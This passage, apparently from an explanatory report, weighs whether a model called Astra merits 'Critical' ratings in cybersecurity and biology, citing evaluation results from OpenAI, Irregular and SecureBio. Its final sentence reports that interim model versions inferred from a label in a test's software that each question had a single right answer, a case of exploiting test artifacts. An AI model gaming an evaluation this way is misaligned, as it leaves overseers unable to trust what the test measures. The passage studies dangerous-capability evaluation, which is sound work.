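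No 2025 rating in either domain had evidence this direct. The model did what the definition describes on products that people use, and the makers of those products can check the flaws. It is less clear that the results cover "many" systems, as the definition requires, since OpenAI's own experts reported on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests added phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". If Irregular's meaning is the right one, the case for Critical is weaker than OpenAI's announcement suggests, though the strongest safeguards would still be easy to justify.

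Biology had no comparable result. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but that test concerns the kind of help relevant to a High rating. OpenAI had introduced a harder task for the Critical rating, predicting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. Lower scores are better on this task, and Astra's 13.13 missed the indicative threshold of 9.40, which OpenAI had published and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also scored 0% on an older test of predicting which proteins would bind to a target, where the threshold was 30%. OpenAI retired that test partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software that each question had a single right answer.
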